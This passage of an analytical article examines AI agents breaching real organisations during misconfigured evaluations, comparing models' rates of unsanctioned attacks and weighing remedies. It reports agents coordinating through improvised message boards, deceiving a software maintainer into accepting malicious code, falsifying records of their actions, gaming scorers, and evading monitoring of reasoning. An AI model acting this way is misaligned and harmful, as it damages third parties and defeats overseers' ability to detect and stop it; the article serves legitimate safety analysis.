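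The benefit is smaller when thousands of agents run side by side, because one of them can start a message board for the rest. If each of n agents does so independently with probability r, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With 20,000 agents, reducing r 100-fold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, lowers this chance only about fivefold, from almost 100% to 18%.

### Other companies and missing denominators

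If the surroundings were the main cause, other companies' models should misbehave in similar tests, and some have. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The news site The Decoder reported that METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, though these were not necessarily breaches.

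These cases make it unlikely that the problem is peculiar to one company's training. But they don't show how often a misconfigured test leads to a breach, because nobody has counted the misconfigured tests in which nothing happened. The reports give some idea of

P(test misconfigured | breach),

whereas a developer needs

P(breach | test misconfigured).

The 93% figure for ExploitGym is more informative because we also know that only 22% of the tasks were unsolved. There is no such base rate for the incidents across companies.

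Some incidents are also more likely to be noticed and reported than others. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. A less conspicuous breach might have gone unreported. Developers may also search the records of tests more thoroughly than those of ordinary use, so the scarcity of reported breaches in deployment is weak evidence that they do not happen there. Estimating how often they happen requires a random sample, such as replayed real conversations, rather than a collection of incidents.

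### Different models in the same test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident during its tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, including those without misbehaviour, in which agents from seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

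| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with Sol. A difference at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than the count of 17 to 2 suggests.

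The setting may also have differed slightly between models. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than Sol, part of the difference between them would be due to the setting. However, AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended.

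AISI later compared two models in a fully simulated scenario. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Context alone therefore does not determine the rate, and a relational statement that omits the model would be wrong for at least one of the two.

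"Astra does this more often than Sol" compares the models without identifying a state inside Astra, so it is not yet an internal statement. Astra might get into some relevant state more often than Sol, or the same state might affect it more strongly. It might also just be better at completing attacks that both models attempt. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would test this last possibility without access to activations, but testing the other two would require looking inside the models.

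Training may explain some differences between models. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity had been trained while agents were already using improvised message boards. During training runs that contributed to the model, cheating, probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common. Agents sometimes earned rewards for this behaviour. This resembles the fine-tuning experiments, in which the training context lastingly changed the model. However, OpenAI has not shown how much less the model would have misbehaved without those rewards.

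### What each remedy assumes

OpenAI and AISI have responded with changes to environments, training and monitoring, which rest on different assumptions about the cause.

| Remedy | Adopted by | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the internet | OpenAI and AISI | The barriers hold, whatever the agents want |
| Check that tasks are solvable as intended | AISI | Impossible tasks contribute to the misbehaviour |
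| Discourage cheating and unauthorised access in training | OpenAI | The tendency is partly learned, and the correction carries over to new settings |
| Monitor agents' written reasoning | OpenAI | Agents write down what they plan before they act |
| Monitor actions during a test | AISI | Someone can recognise a dangerous action in time to stop it |

Restricting access does not require knowing the motive, a considerable advantage when the evidence for it is so uncertain. But it addresses only one condition, and many useful agents need internet access. AISI's check on tasks depends more directly on a relational explanation. OpenAI also blames impossible tasks, but its published plan doesn't include a similar check for its evaluations.

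None of these remedies depends on whether the agents wanted information about the scorer or solutions to their tasks. It would matter for a remedy that neither organisation lists, which is telling agents truthfully how the scorer works. If Wijk and colleagues are right, this would have removed the main reason for the attack. The agents could then have submitted the answers they had worked out, and OpenAI would have had inflated scores instead of a breach. If the agents mainly wanted legitimate solutions, telling them about the scorer would have made less difference.

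Instructions may not be enough to prevent breaches. AISI says it had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing their internet access. But the agents in OpenAI's test were told to use only the intended method, and they put great effort into getting round that instruction. In its products, OpenAI uses a system prompt with more general instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. This prompt may have contributed to the 100-fold reduction, but OpenAI would have to test it without the other changes to know how much.

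OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement in hindsight, although the agents' reasoning was unusually easy to read. The agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but did little to hide their reasoning. Such monitoring would be less useful for a model that writes less about its plans, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does.

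Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

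A sealed simulation could test several of the proposed causes together. Researchers could give agents either solvable or impossible tasks, tell only some of them how the scorer works, and let only some of them read messages from other agents, making eight combinations. The original research model is unavailable, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and is still in use. If telling Sol how the scorer worked greatly reduced attacks on impossible tasks, that would be better evidence for the motive METR's investigators proposed than more labelling would be. Repeating the experiment with Astra would show whether the same change in context also reduces attacks by a model that attacks more often.
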